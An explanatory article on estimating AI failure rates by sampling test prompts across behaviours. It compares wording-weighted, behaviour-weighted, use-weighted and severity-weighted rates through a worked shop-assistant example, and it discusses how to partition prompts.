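# Sampling test cases evenly across behaviours to estimate AI failure rates

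## Test cases, behaviours and three different failure rates

Developers and outside testers judge an AI system partly by its failure rate, which is how often its responses break a stated standard. The inputs to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives, are called prompts. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testers run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand, grade the replies and report the share that failed. That share depends on the list of prompts as well as the model, since a list may hold hundreds of ways to ask for one thing and only one way to ask for another. Sampling evenly across behaviours is a family of methods for dealing with this. The tester groups prompts by what the system is asked to do, then chooses how much each group should count, rather than letting that depend on how many phrasings happen to be in the list.

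A *test case* is one prompt, or one scenario if the system has to act over several steps, together with the rule that decides whether the response is a failure. The rule is part of the test case because the same reply can pass under one rule and fail under another. For example, a correct sum with no working shown passes if the rule checks only the answer, but fails if the rule also requires working. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases used to compare models. It has 544 prompts on elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A second model checks each reply against the prompt's reference answer or marking rubric and returns yes or no.

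The *wording* of a prompt is its exact text, format and order. A *behaviour* is a set of prompts that ask the same thing of the system, so that one standard of success applies to all of them. "Where's my parcel?" and "Please give me the delivery status of my order" are two wordings within one behaviour. The term here refers to a group of inputs, rather than something the system does. A *partition* assigns every prompt to exactly one behaviour. Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark this way, with 136 families that each contain a seed prompt and three variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter the layout of an image while keeping the logic of the task. Deciding whether two prompts ask the same thing is harder than it looks, but for now we will take the grouping as given.

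A model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so each prompt has its own probability of failure. Kelly and colleagues estimate it by asking six times; one wrong reply in six gives an estimate of about 17%. Getting from many prompts to one number then requires an average, and an average requires weights. Write f(x) for the probability that the system fails on prompt x, and w(x) for the weight of that prompt, with all the weights adding up to 1. The *failure rate* is

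F = Σ w(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over every prompt in the population. A failure rate is always an average over some population of prompts with some weights, even when whoever publishes it mentions neither.

### One assistant, three rates

Suppose a shop runs a customer assistant, and people use it for only four things.

| Behaviour | Wordings | Failure rate | Wordings that fail | Share of use |
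|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an order | 600 | 1% | 6 | 50% |
| Changing an address | 300 | 2% | 6 | 30% |
| Returning a damaged item | 90 | 10% | 9 | 15% |
| Disputing a charge | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the assistant always or never fails on a given wording, and that a customer with a given need is equally likely to use any of the wordings for that need.

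The *wording-weighted rate* counts every distinct prompt text equally. There are 1,000 texts:

(6 + 6 + 9 + 5) / 1,000 = 26 / 1,000 = 2.6%

The *use-weighted rate* counts each behaviour in proportion to how often users call for it:

0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 5.1%

The *behaviour-weighted rate* counts the four behaviours equally, however many wordings each one has:

(1% + 2% + 10% + 50%) / 4 = 15.75%

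The largest figure is about six times the smallest, even though all three describe the same assistant. Each is the exact chance of a failure under a different method of random selection. The chance is 2.6% if we draw one of the 1,000 texts at random, and 5.1% if we draw one request at random from the shop's traffic. It is 15.75% if we first choose one of the four behaviours, each equally likely, and then draw one of that behaviour's wordings at random.

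Disputed charges account for most of the difference between the three rates. They make up 1% of the texts, 5% of the use and 25% of the behaviours, and they contribute 19%, 49% and 79% of the respective totals. Weights matter only when failure rates differ between behaviours. If the assistant failed on 4% of the wordings in every behaviour, all three rates would be 4%. Weighting by wordings can also make a system look worse. If the order of the failure rates were reversed, so that the assistant failed half the time on order tracking and 1% of the time on disputed charges, the wording-weighted rate would rise to about 33% while the behaviour-weighted rate would stay at 15.75%.

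Two of the rates are also equal whenever every behaviour has the same number of wordings. *Humanity's First Exam* has four prompts in each of its 136 families, so averaging single-try accuracy over all 544 prompts gives the same figure as averaging within each family first and then across families.

### The same effect in published results

The size of the gap varies widely in real evaluations. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) reanalyses public results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. An older open model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scores 79.69% when every subject counts equally and 79.55% when every question does. Doubling the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects lowers its score to 77.62%. The 15 models in the data rank the same under all three weightings. Testers can easily confuse the target weights, which define the quantity to estimate, with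 the sampling plan, which determines where they collect data. Hait's framework separates the two, so a tester can sample cases in one proportion and weight the results in another.

SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, some of which supply far more tasks than others. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) recalculated the scores of 134 submissions with equal weight for each repository. One of the two submissions tied for first fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, and the largest shift for any submission was 12 points. Huang notes that a raw score still "remains valid for the released mix" of tasks.

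The gap can be even wider when one group fails often and also makes up much of the data. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) covers nine models that had to produce output in a strict machine-readable format and got another try after a failed attempt. The failure rate across all attempts is 28.2%, while the plain mean of the nine models' own rates is 16.7%. Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the rate across all attempts drops to 9.3%. The groups here are models rather than behaviours, but the arithmetic is the same as in the shop example. The difference is that the group sizes now pull the rate across all attempts up.

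Drawing prompts from a different population can affect a failure rate more than any reweighting of the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers two populations. The first consists of difficult conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic", so they should not be read as the frequency of harm in daily use. The second is roughly representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns in it would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning about difficult prompts.

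### Sampling error

So far the tester has known every failure rate exactly. Usually the tester has only a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different estimate. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of results. A 95% *confidence interval* is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 samples out of 100.

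Suppose the shop's tester draws 400 texts at random from the list of 1,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, and finds a failure rate of 2.6%. The standard error is √(0.026 × 0.974 / 400), or about 0.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 1.0% to 4.2%. Both 5.1% and 15.75% lie outside it. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of weights, so drawing ten times as many texts would only make the estimate of 2.6% more precise. Sampling error is often the bigger problem, though. The interval around Huang's 76.8% runs from 69.0% to 83.3%, which is far wider than the 2.4 points by which reweighting moved that score.

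The right interval again depends on the population. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The simple formula suits the wider set, but it gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed list, because a tester who has run every question on the list doesn't need to allow for chance in which questions were included.

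### Reordering the options of a question

In the shop example, somebody had to judge that all 600 texts ask about tracking an order. A few kinds of rewriting don't require that judgement, because they cannot change what the prompt asks.

Suppose a multiple-choice question is which of four planets is the largest, with the options Mars, Venus, Jupiter and Mercury labelled A to D. The options can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a tester who stores every order has 24 different texts but only one question. Jupiter is always the correct answer, and the order determines its letter. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, therefore track the content a model picks and ignore the letter. By their count, a model that always replies "A" changes its answer each time A is a different planet.

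Two texts are related here if one is a reordering of the other. Every text is related to itself (*reflexive*). If the first is a reordering of the second, the second is a reordering of the first (*symmetric*). If the first is related to the second and the second to the third, the first is related to the third (*transitive*). A relation with these three properties is an *equivalence relation*, and it always divides its set into classes that don't overlap. If two classes shared a text, transitivity would relate everything in one to everything in the other, and they would be a single class. Many natural relations aren't equivalence relations. For example, "differs by at most one word from" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, because a chain of one-word changes can lead from a question about a parcel to a question about a refund.

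The 24 reorderings form a *group*, because doing one after another always gives one of the 24, one of them leaves everything where it was, and each can be undone by one of the 24. A group *acts* on prompts when its operations turn prompts into prompts and doing two in succession has the same effect as doing their combination. The *orbit* of a prompt is everything that the operations can turn it into. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition for inputs of any kind. The orbit of the planet question is its 24 texts.

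Orbits form a partition, and the reason is the equivalence relation in another guise. The operation that does nothing makes "lies in the same orbit as" reflexive, the undoing operations make it symmetric, and combination makes it transitive. Diaconis and Howes (2025), in *Random sampling of partitions and contingency tables*, start from this fact: a finite group acting on a finite set splits it into disjoint orbits. A test of 100 different four-option questions, in all their orders, has 2,400 texts in 100 orbits, and no text sits in two of them. (This supposes that the four options of each question differ; with repeats, orbits come out in unequal sizes.)

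A group action is an *exact symmetry* of a task if applying it never changes the correct response, or changes it in a known way. Reordering the answer options qualifies for ordinary questions, but not for a question with an option like "both A and B", whose meaning depends on which answers are labelled A and B. Paraphrase does not qualify, although it is the kind of rewriting that testers would most like to treat as an exact symmetry. The families in *Humanity's First Exam* aren't orbits either, because their variants come from case-by-case editing rather than a fixed set of reversible operations.

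The tester also chooses the group, which determines how the prompts are divided into orbits. The number of possible orders reaches 3,628,800 for a question with ten options, and *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes running the full set as extremely costly and uses smaller sets instead. One of these is the set of rotations, which move every option along by the same number of places, with those at the end wrapping round to the front. For four options, the rotations form a group of four, which divides the 24 texts into six orbits of four instead of one orbit of 24.

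All this is a property of the task, and whether a model's answers conform to it has to be measured. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found that GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT were both notably sensitive to order. Stronger models seem less sensitive. Across 41 downloadable models, Ok and colleagues found that the share of questions whose answer changes when the options are rotated closely tracks accuracy, falling as accuracy rises. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that shuffling the choices in a law-school admission test had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of eight reasoning models. However, Ku measured average accuracy, which can hold steady while individual answers flip in both directions.

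The *orbit average* is the system's failure rate over all the rewritings of one prompt. If a model picks the wrong planet in 6 of the 24 orders, the orbit average is 25%, whichever order the tester started from. Suppose the test contains all 24 orders of this question and one order of a second question, which the model gets wrong in every order. The model fails on 7 of the 25 texts, or 28%. If each question counts equally, its failure rate is the mean of the two orbit averages, 25% and 100%, which is 62.5%.

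## What makes two prompts the same behaviour

Except in special cases such as reordered answer options, testers have to decide whether two prompts ask the same thing. They can go by what the prompts mean, the correct response, the requirement that the prompts test, or what makes the system fail. The choice hardly matters for "Where's my parcel?" and "Please give me the delivery status of my order", but it matters for harder pairs and can change the failure rate.

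### Same meaning

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two texts as meaning the same thing if each implies the other in context, a test called *two-way entailment*. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other as replies to a question about the capital of France, though "Paris" alone implies nothing. They acknowledge that "theories of meaning are contested", so a tester who uses their test relies on a partly disputed account of meaning.

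Whether two prompts count as the same behaviour depends largely on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are nearly interchangeable when the speaker has one pet. Replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" in "I dislike chihuahuas" does change the meaning, because the speaker may love other dogs. In the shop from the previous section, the text "I want my money back" doesn't show which behaviour it belongs to. It could come from a customer returning a broken kettle or from one disputing a charge after paying twice.

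Researchers also disagree about how much a paraphrase may change. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, found 25 tasks that the literature treats as paraphrasing. They class changing a text's politeness as preserving its meaning exactly, but adapting it for another region, for example by changing the price of rice from a dollar a pound to €1.50 for half a kilo, as preserving it only roughly.

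By this standard, a polite and a hostile version of one factual question are the same behaviour. Models don't always do equally well on both. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o, which scored 80.8% on the very polite versions and 84.8% on the very rude ones, a difference of two questions in fifty. Other studies found different effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that a neutral or very polite tone beat a very rude one in 27 of 36 comparisons, though Gemini's performance was largely stable. A later paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best under a threatening tone.

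The two prompts belong in the same group if the question and its answer are the same, because the average within a behaviour should capture sensitivity to tone. There is a reason to split the group if the shop requires its assistant to calm angry customers. A reply that suits the polite request may then be a failure for the hostile one, even though both customers want the same thing.

### Same correct response

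"What is the emergency phone number?" means the same in English and French, but the right answer depends on where the caller is. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) collected 44 questions of this kind, including the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year, in 12 languages. In languages other than English, the 32 models they tested gave the US answer 50% of the time on average, although the US answer matched only 26% of the reference answers. A tester who grouped the translations and graded them against one answer key would count some of these errors as successes.

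The translations count as one behaviour if the grading rule is general enough to cover them all. No fixed number is right for every translation, but the rule "gives the number for the user's country" applies to all of them. Language only weakly indicates the user's country, since French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries.

Medicine has harder cases, because experts disagree about whether the answer should vary at all. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the culture, while doctors and language-technology researchers had no consensus. A drug works the same way everywhere, but treatment guidelines differ. American guidelines for deciding who needs osteoporosis treatment combine bone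 density with a tool of about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use about fifty variables on top of bone density, gender and age. Most multilingual medical tests translate the question and keep the original answer. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that distinguishes the questions for which this is safe.

A shared answer isn't enough to make two prompts the same behaviour. "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 50 + 6?" both have the answer 56, and grouping by answer would put every yes-or-no question into one of two groups. The correct response is more useful for separating behaviours, because two prompts that need different grading rules belong in different behaviours, whatever they have in common.

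### Same requirement

A tester can also define behaviours by what the system is supposed to do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test six behaviours that they think support users' control over their own lives, such as helping a student learn without giving the answer away. Each behaviour has its own marking scheme. On the learning tests, a response starts with ten points and loses seven if it states the final answer. A question about linear regression and one about an essay can therefore belong to the same behaviour, even though they differ in meaning and need different replies.

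| Pair of prompts | Same meaning | Same correct response | Same requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question, asked politely and rudely | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless there is a rule about hostile users |
| "What is the emergency phone number?" in English and French | Yes | Often not | Yes: give the local number |
| Requests for hints on regression and on an essay | No | No | Yes: help without giving the answer |
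| "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 50 + 6?" | No | Yes | Yes: calculate correctly |

Grouping prompts by requirement produces broad groups that often overlap. A student might ask for a hint and get a fact wrong in the question, so the prompt tests both teaching and correcting misinformation. Since a partition allows each prompt only one behaviour, the tester has to either pick the main requirement or enter the prompt as two test cases with different grading rules and partition the test cases instead.

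### Same cause of failure

For someone who wants to repair a system, the useful way to group prompts is by why the system fails on them. Test designers sometimes try to make each wrong answer reflect a single cause. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge the use of personal information about a user, rejects any scenario whose wrong option could come from more than one type of error. This ties each wrong option to one intended mistake, but a model may still go wrong in some other way.

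The main problem is that causes differ between systems, so the table has no column for them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the same yes-or-no votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral on 50.0%. It's reasonable to treat the four versions as one behaviour for GPT-5.4, but much less so for Mistral. Equal average scores wouldn't show that the versions are one behaviour. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) notes that a model could score 60% in each of two languages and fail on entirely different questions.

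If each model had its own partition, their behaviour-weighted rates would not be comparable. Grouping by cause also requires failures to look at, which the tester doesn't have until the test is over. Grouping by how agents work isn't an easy substitute. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) found that grouping tasks by agents' past steps, edits and errors could not replace grouping them by outcome. Grouping by outcome is bad for estimating a failure rate, because if all the failing prompts form one behaviour and all the passing prompts another, the behaviour-weighted rate is 50% for every system that sometimes fails.

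The previous section's definition of a behaviour is closest to grouping prompts by meaning and requirement, with the correct response as a check. Causes are more useful after the test, for sorting the failures it found.

### Taxonomies and grids

The simplest way to build groups is to write a list of categories and sort the prompts into them. *A2Eval* (2026) did this for 24,519 test examples meant for robots, using an automated agent to assign the labels. Spatial and geometric tasks made up 43.1% of the collection, and physical cause and effect made up 1.5%. Capping each category at 500 examples changed these shares to 13.2% and 9.7%.

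Testers don't need to sort prompts into categories if they write the prompts for each category. *SpecEval* (2025) starts from statements in a developer's published rules for its models. A model expands each statement into a few scenarios and each scenario into specific prompts, so each prompt's category is known from the start. People then check a random sample of the prompts for quality and realism.

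A grid has one cell for each combination of items from several lists. Ten requirements, four types of user and five kinds of scenario make 200 cells, and three prompts per cell make 600 test cases. Mor-Lan and colleagues' test set crosses 44 questions with 49 places, giving 2,156 reference answers. A full grid soon becomes too large as more lists are added. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) instead used 30 scenarios in each area of emotional support, told the model that wrote them never to repeat a combination of occupation and cultural background, and had other models screen out duplicates.

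A grid gives equal weight to the categories in each dimension only when every cell is filled. Suppose one of the ten requirements makes no sense for one type of user, so the tester drops five cells. That requirement now has 15 of the 195 remaining cells, and its weight unintentionally falls from 10% to 7.7%.

### Embeddings and k-means

When testers already have thousands of prompts but no list of categories, they often use a program to find the groups. A language model first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so each text becomes a point in space. An algorithm called *k-means* then divides the points into k groups, where the tester chooses k. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its points.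 It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

For each of their six behaviours, Sturgeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 candidate prompts and score them for quality. They kept the best 2,000, computed their embeddings, reduced the number of dimensions, and used k-means to form 500 clusters. They used the prompt nearest each cluster's centre in the test. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) describes a variant for a limited budget, which takes one task from every cluster before taking a second from any.

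These clusters can spread a test out within a behaviour, but treating them as behaviours would be a mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues chose 500 clusters because they needed 500 tests, and k-means could just as easily have produced 50 or 1,000. Prompts with similar content also don't always make the same request. "Cancel my order" and "Don't cancel my order" share nearly all their words, but a tester should never grade them by the same rule.

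K-means can also bring back the weighting by number of wordings that the tester wanted to avoid. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres, so it puts more centres where there are many points. Suppose one behaviour has 100 wordings, half at position 0 on a line and half at position 1, and another has two wordings, at 10 and 12. With two centres, k-means separates the behaviours. Adding a third centre reduces the total by 100 × 0.5² = 25 if it splits the large behaviour, but only by 2 × 1² = 2 if it splits the small one. K-means therefore splits the large behaviour, even though the small one's wordings are farther apart. If the tester then draws one prompt per cluster, the behaviour with more wordings gets two-thirds of the weight.

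Other clustering methods replace k with a threshold for how close two texts must be to share a cluster, and the clusters change with the threshold. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with a person's grouping of answers to open questions. When the distance threshold was raised from 0.05 to 0.15, the clusters' agreement with the person fell from 82% to 66% of pairs of answers. *UpBench* (2025) clustered the marking criteria of freelance jobs instead of the prompts, and chose a cut-off that gave 20 readable groups to report how often agents failed in each.

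### Two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues used their test of meaning to group a model's answers to a question. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, with the question placed before both answers. A small language model classifies whether the old answer implies the new one, contradicts it or does neither, then repeats this with the answers swapped. The new answer joins the group if both results are "implies", and starts its own group if it matches none.

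Kuhn and colleagues checked the procedure against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two question sets and found that it was right 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. Accuracy dropped to 61% when they made the model's answers so random that many were nonsense. Comparing a new text with just one member of each group saves time, but it assumes that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, which is sometimes untrue of real judgements.

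Prompts need an extra step, since a question doesn't imply anything in the way a statement does. One solution is to turn each request into a statement about the user, such as "The customer wants to know where the order is", and compare the statements.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) surveys later methods and shows that most keep the grouping step and change what happens before or after it. Many now use a large language model to judge whether two answers are the same. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses several variants of one model to judge each pair, which produces a lower and an upper probability that the two answers are the same. Two answers can share a group if the lower probability is at least one half. Using the upper probability instead merges some of these groups, so the method produces both a fine partition and a coarse one.

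A larger judge doesn't necessarily group better. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o-mini and a much smaller entailment model each agreed with the human grouping on about 85% of pairs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language-model judges scored about 94% on short factual questions, and their usual mistake was to separate wordy refusals that meant the same thing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) inspected 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged and found 8% of the merges clearly wrong. Entailment can also be the wrong test. Two commands to a computer program are the same if they call the same function with equivalent arguments, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) got much better results on such commands with exact text matching. These studies all grouped outputs, many of them short, so I expect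 more errors on long prompts.

A single wrong merge can badly distort the estimated failure rate. If a program merged damaged returns with disputed charges in the shop example, the combined group would have 100 wordings with 14 failures, and the behaviour-weighted rate would fall from 15.75% to (1% + 2% + 14%) / 3, or about 5.7%.

### Evenness depends on the partition

The main objection to even sampling applies even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the shop decides that double charges and unfamiliar charges are different problems. Of the ten wordings for disputing a charge, four concern double charges and six concern unfamiliar ones, and the assistant fails on half of each. There are now five behaviours:

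(1% + 2% + 10% + 50% + 50%) / 5 = 22.6%

The rate was 15.75% before the split, and the assistant hasn't changed. If the shop had instead split order tracking into six behaviours, one for each delivery company, with a 1% failure rate in each, the average would have been 68% / 9, or about 7.6%. A developer can therefore lower the estimate by splitting behaviours with low failure rates, and a critic can raise it by splitting those with high failure rates.

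| Partition of the shop's 1,000 texts | Behaviours | Behaviour-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1 | 2.6% |
| Tracking and addresses; returns and disputes | 2 | 7.7% |
| The original four | 4 | 15.75% |
| Disputed charges split in two | 5 | 22.6% |
| Every text separate | 1,000 | 2.6% |

Both ends of the table give the wording-weighted rate because wordings count equally within each behaviour here. Splitting behaviours more finely therefore doesn't bring the tester closer to a true value. The use-weighted rate stays at 5.1% however finely behaviours are split, as long as each new behaviour is weighted by its own share of use.

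### The principle of indifference

Probability theory has an old version of this problem. The principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, gives alternatives equal probabilities when we know no reason to favour any of them. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells Keynes's example of a book we haven't seen. Its cover is either red or not red, so the probability of red is one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue also get one half each, and the three add up to 1.5. The shop's tester can do the same by dividing the texts into disputed charges and everything else. Disputed charges then get half of the weight, and the failure rate is 26.1%.

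A popular reply is to apply the principle only to the finest partition. If we toss two coins, we shouldn't treat "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" as equally likely, because one head can happen in two ways. Norton objects that this works for coins because we know how they were tossed, and that often no finest partition exists. Colours, for example, form a continuous range, and probabilities spread evenly over wavelength aren't even over frequency. Prompts do have a finest partition, in which every text is separate, but weighting every text equally gives the wording-weighted rate again.

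Norton also gives a finite example, which is closer to a test set. Thirteen squares form a diamond, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. If every row has probability 1/5, the single squares at the top and bottom have 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column has at least 2/5. But there is equally good reason to give every column the same probability, and then the middle column would have 1/5. If we read the rows as requirements and the columns as types of user, this is a grid with missing cells, and no choice of weights makes the row totals equal and the column totals equal too.

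The comparison is imperfect. The probabilities of the book's colours contradict one another because they describe the same book, whereas 15.75% and 22.6% are different averages of the same results and can both be correct. The contradiction returns if someone reads either rate as the chance that the next request will fail. Norton's solution is to keep treating alternatives alike when nothing distinguishes them, but not to require that probabilities express this. A tester could do the equivalent by publishing the failure rate of each behaviour without an overall average.

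### Replies to the objection

Most testers want an overall number. They can make it harder to manipulate by publishing the partition before running the test, so that nobody can split the behaviours that turned out badly. Every system then gets the same groups, which makes comparisons fair even if the groups are somewhat arbitrary.

Deriving the partition from a specification goes further, because outsiders can check the reason for the groups. But the groups still depend on arbitrary choices in how the specification was written. Somebody had to decide whether "be honest and polite" was one rule or two, probably without thinking about test weights. Asking experts for weights has a similar weakness. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that when people estimate probabilities for a list of events, their answers lean towards equal shares for whatever events are listed.

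Nested weights help when a behaviour is later split. If the shop fixes four main behaviours at 25% each and later splits one into double charges and unfamiliar charges, those two get 12.5% each and the rate stays at 15.75%. The tester can add any amount of detail below the top level and has to justify only the top level. Reporting rates at several levels, as in the table above, shows readers how much the results depend on the choice of level. If one system beats another at every level, readers don't need to decide which level is right.

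A more ambitious answer avoids sharp boundaries between behaviours. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) let near-duplicates share their weight. They place the tasks in a space where similar tasks are close together and draw a ball of fixed radius around each. Every point inside a ball counts equally, and its weight is split evenly among all the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's final weight is its share of the total.

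Suppose the shop's behaviours lie on a line, far apart, except that the two kinds of disputed charge are only 0.2 apart. With a radius of 1, each of the other three behaviours has an interval of length 2 to itself. The two disputed charges together cover a length of 2.2, which they share equally. The total length is 8.2, so the failure rate is

(2 × 1% + 2 × 2% + 2 × 10% + 2.2 × 50%) / 8.2 ≈ 16.6%

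Splitting the behaviour has raised the rate by less than one percentage point, instead of almost seven. But the tester still has to choose the distance measure and the radius. With a radius of 0.05, the two intervals no longer overlap, so all five behaviours count equally and the rate is 22.6% again.

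## Equal weight for each behaviour or weight by use

After settling the partition, the tester still has to choose weights for the behaviours, and that choice can determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose the shop updates its assistant. Failures on order tracking rise from 1% to 4%, failures on disputed charges fall from 50% to 30%, and nothing else changes. The behaviour-weighted rate improves from 15.75% to 11.5%, while the use-weighted rate worsens from 5.1% to 5.6%. The shop has to decide which rate matters before it can approve or reject the update.

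The argument for counting behaviours equally has three premises:

1. The number of wordings that a behaviour has in a test set is an accident of how somebody collected the prompts.
2. Nobody knows how often users will call for each behaviour, and the pattern will change anyway.
3. The behaviours that users rarely call for may include those with the gravest failures.

Therefore, the argument goes, each behaviour should count the same.

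### Are wording counts accidents?

If the shop's tester uses a language model to add another 600 ways of asking to track an order, and the assistant fails on 1% of those too, the failure rate weighted by number of wordings falls from 2.6% to 2.0% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

When the texts come from real customers, though, the counts are some evidence of use. A common need tends to attract more distinct wordings than a rare one, and in the shop example the behaviours rank the same by wordings as by use. A tester who discards the counts may be discarding the only evidence about use. More importantly, this premise is only a reason to reject wording weights, and it doesn't favour equal weights over any other replacement.

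### How much does anyone know about future use?

In software engineering, the *operational profile* is the probability of each input in real use. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, list several reasons to distrust it. A new product has no usage data, usage can change a lot over a product's life, and different users need different things from the same component. AI developers have the last problem too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in fields such as cybersecurity have to apply for Mythos. One model therefore has at least two patterns of use.

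But a developer with a running service has data on use, as OpenAI's forecasts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations show. Even partial knowledge of use can rule out many failure rates. If disputed charges grew and the other three behaviours shrank in proportion, disputed charges would have to rise from 5% to about 28% of requests before the original assistant's use-weighted rate reached 15.75%. A shop that expects them to stay between 2% and 10% can forecast a rate between 3.7% and 7.5%, which excludes 15.75% and reflects the shop's uncertainty better than a single figure would.

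A shop that knew nothing about how often each behaviour comes up in use could say only that the failure rate is between 1% and 50%. Weighting each behaviour equally gives one figure in that range, but the only justification for choosing it is the principle of indifference, which can give a different figure if the behaviours are divided up differently.

### Are rare behaviours the dangerous ones?

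Chen and colleagues report an argument that testers should examine inputs that rarely occur in normal operation, because the software may otherwise handle unusual situations badly. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, agree that catastrophic failures can be so rare that only a test aimed at them will find them in time.

Some rare failures are serious, which is a good reason to include rare behaviours in the test but a poor reason to weight all behaviours equally. Equal weighting counts a rare, harmless request, such as a customer asking a shop's AI assistant for a birthday poem, as much as a disputed charge. It can also hide a serious failure, because with 1,000 behaviours, total failure on one adds only 0.1 percentage points to the behaviour-weighted rate. Someone worried about a particular failure would do better to set a separate limit on the failure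 rate for that behaviour.

So the three premises don't establish the conclusion. I think a better defence of equal weights is that some standards have nothing to do with frequency. If a specification lists twenty requirements, a developer may want to know how fully the system meets them as a set, and a requirement that seldom comes up is still just as binding. Chen and colleagues quote a similar, earlier remark by Hamlet that "software quality does not intuitively depend on normal usage."

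### Weighting by use

The use-weighted rate is the average failure rate that users experience. At a rate of 5.1%, the shop should expect about 51 failures in the next 1,000 requests, and it can check this by counting them. It can't check the behaviour-weighted rate by counting failures in ordinary traffic. The use-weighted rate also avoids the earlier problem with splitting behaviours.

The main weakness of weighting by use is that it describes an average user who may not exist. A customer who contacts the shop only about disputed charges encounters a failure half the time. Failures also change how people use the assistant. If customers learn that it mishandles disputes and start phoning instead, so that disputes drop from 5% to 2% of requests, the use-weighted rate falls to 3.7%, although the assistant is no better. Someone trying to get a fraudulent refund will use whichever behaviour fails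 most, so the shop's exposure to attackers depends on the highest failure rate rather than an average.

Weighting by use can also require very large samples. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests, drawn from the operational profile, to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs. Even if one successful test in each of 100 classes is as good as 100 random tests, those tests support only an upper limit of about 1 in 25 on the failure rate.

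### Weighting by severity

A tester can go further and multiply each behaviour's share of use by the cost of a failure. Suppose a failure costs the shop $2 for order tracking, $10 for a changed address, $20 for a return and $50 for a disputed charge. The expected cost per request is

0.50 × 1% × $2 + 0.30 × 2% × $10 + 0.15 × 10% × $20 + 0.05 × 50% × $50 = $1.62

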